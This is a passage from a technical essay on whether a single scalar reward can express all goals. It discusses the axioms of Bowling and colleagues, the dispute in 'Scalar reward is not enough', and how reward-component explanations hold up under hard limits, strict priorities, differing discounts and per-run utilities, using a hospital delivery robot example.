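According to Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, all goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling and colleagues work out which preferences fit this description. The first four of their five axioms are the standard ones for expected utility: preferences must cover every pair of options, contain no cycles, satisfy independence and be *continuous*. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B. Strict priorities violate continuity. If avoiding collisions takes strict priority and only C risks a collision, any chance of C makes the mix worse than B.

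The fifth axiom concerns time. It requires that adding the same event $t$ to the start of two histories multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$, both depending only on the latest event, such that

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

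where $t\cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $t$ added at the start.

Without the fifth axiom, a single reward still exists, but it can depend on the whole history. For the two wards, the reward would be 1 whenever the smaller of the two delivery counts goes up. The first delivery in the left ward would give a reward of 0, and the first one in the right ward would then give 1. An agent that remembers both counts can maximize this reward by standard methods, and it would serve both wards. This goal can therefore be expressed as a single reward, but not as a weighted sum with a separate term for each ward.

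In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) dispute Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton's claim that maximizing a single reward is enough to produce intelligence. Silver and colleagues regard multiple objectives as a special case that a general solution would cover, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They point out that weighted sums miss some trade-offs and can't express strict priorities. They also argue that an agent with separate rewards can adapt quickly when priorities change, can explain its trade-offs, and is less likely to pursue one number at the expense of safety.

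The convexity result weakens the first of these arguments only when averages over runs are all that matter and policies can be random. The argument about strict priorities is correct, but Bowling and colleagues would reply that such goals violate continuity. The arguments about adaptation and explanation don't depend on what a single reward can express, and they hold even for an ordinary weighted sum.

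Much of the remaining disagreement is about which goals count as reasonable. A preference for staying within an energy limit looks irrational if each shift is a separate outcome, but it can satisfy independence if the outcome is a whole month with a fixed energy budget. Pitis's result is harder to dismiss because each objective satisfies the axioms by itself, and the conflict appears only when they are combined.

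Skalse and Abate describe another difficult kind of goal, one about what an agent could do, such as a robot always being *able* to return to its charger. In one known building, a reward can penalize every state from which the robot can't reach the charger, but no single reward works in every building. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that Markovian rewards can't express some tasks, but it also provides efficient algorithms that decide whether a reward exists for a given task and construct one if it does.

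### What the labels still explain

A reward head can have a faithful label under any of these rules, because the rule doesn't change what the component responds to. The link between component values and the agent's decision does change:

| Rule | Do component values add up to the score? | What a reward bar means |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on an average | Yes, with the multiplier as a weight | A trade-off at the current multiplier |
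| Smooth utility of average returns | No | Its share of a small change, after reweighting |
| Strict priority | No | The first difference beyond the tolerance decides |
| Different discount factors | Yes, with weights that depend on the past | A reason at the current weights only |
| Expected utility of returns | No | A change in an average, which may not explain the choice |

Under a hard limit, the bars can be accurate but incomplete. At a multiplier of 1, the fast policy is better by 4 on deliveries and worse by 4 on energy, so the bars cancel. The robot is fast on half of its shifts because of the limit of 4, which has no bar.

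For a smooth utility of average returns, Skalse and Abate suggest improving the policy by following the gradient

$$\nabla u(J_1,\dots,J_m)=\sum_i\frac{\partial u}{\partial J_i}\,\nabla J_i,$$

where $J_i$ is the average return of component $i$. This is again a weighted sum, but the weights depend on the current policy. If $u=\log J_1+\log J_2$ and the wards average 8 and 2 deliveries, the weights are 1/8 and 1/2, so an extra delivery in the neglected ward counts four times as much. At (5, 5), the weights are equal.

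Under a strict priority, the sizes of the lower-priority bars don't matter once a higher-priority component has settled the choice. If collisions rank above speed and the difference in collisions exceeds the tolerance, a long bar for speed can't outweigh even a short bar for collisions. A short list of reasons built by adding up advantages and disadvantages would therefore misdescribe the choice.

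When components have different discount factors, the differences between the same two options can change from one day to the next. On the first day, playing once before working scores 0.50 higher on play and 0.30 lower on work than working immediately. On the second day, after the weights change, the differences are +0.25 and −0.27, so the decision reverses although the situation looks the same.

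When the combining rule is applied to each run separately, bars that compare average returns can have the wrong sign. If the hospital judges every shift by its worse-served ward, the robot should serve both wards rather than flip a coin to choose one. The average returns are (4, 4) for serving both and (5, 5) for the coin flip, so both bars are −1, although serving both is better by 4 under the hospital's rule. Any split of that 4 between the wards would be arbitrary, as it was for the extra value of a cup that is both full and delivered. A chart of the joint outcomes would explain the choice better, because it would show that the coin flip leaves one ward without water on every shift.
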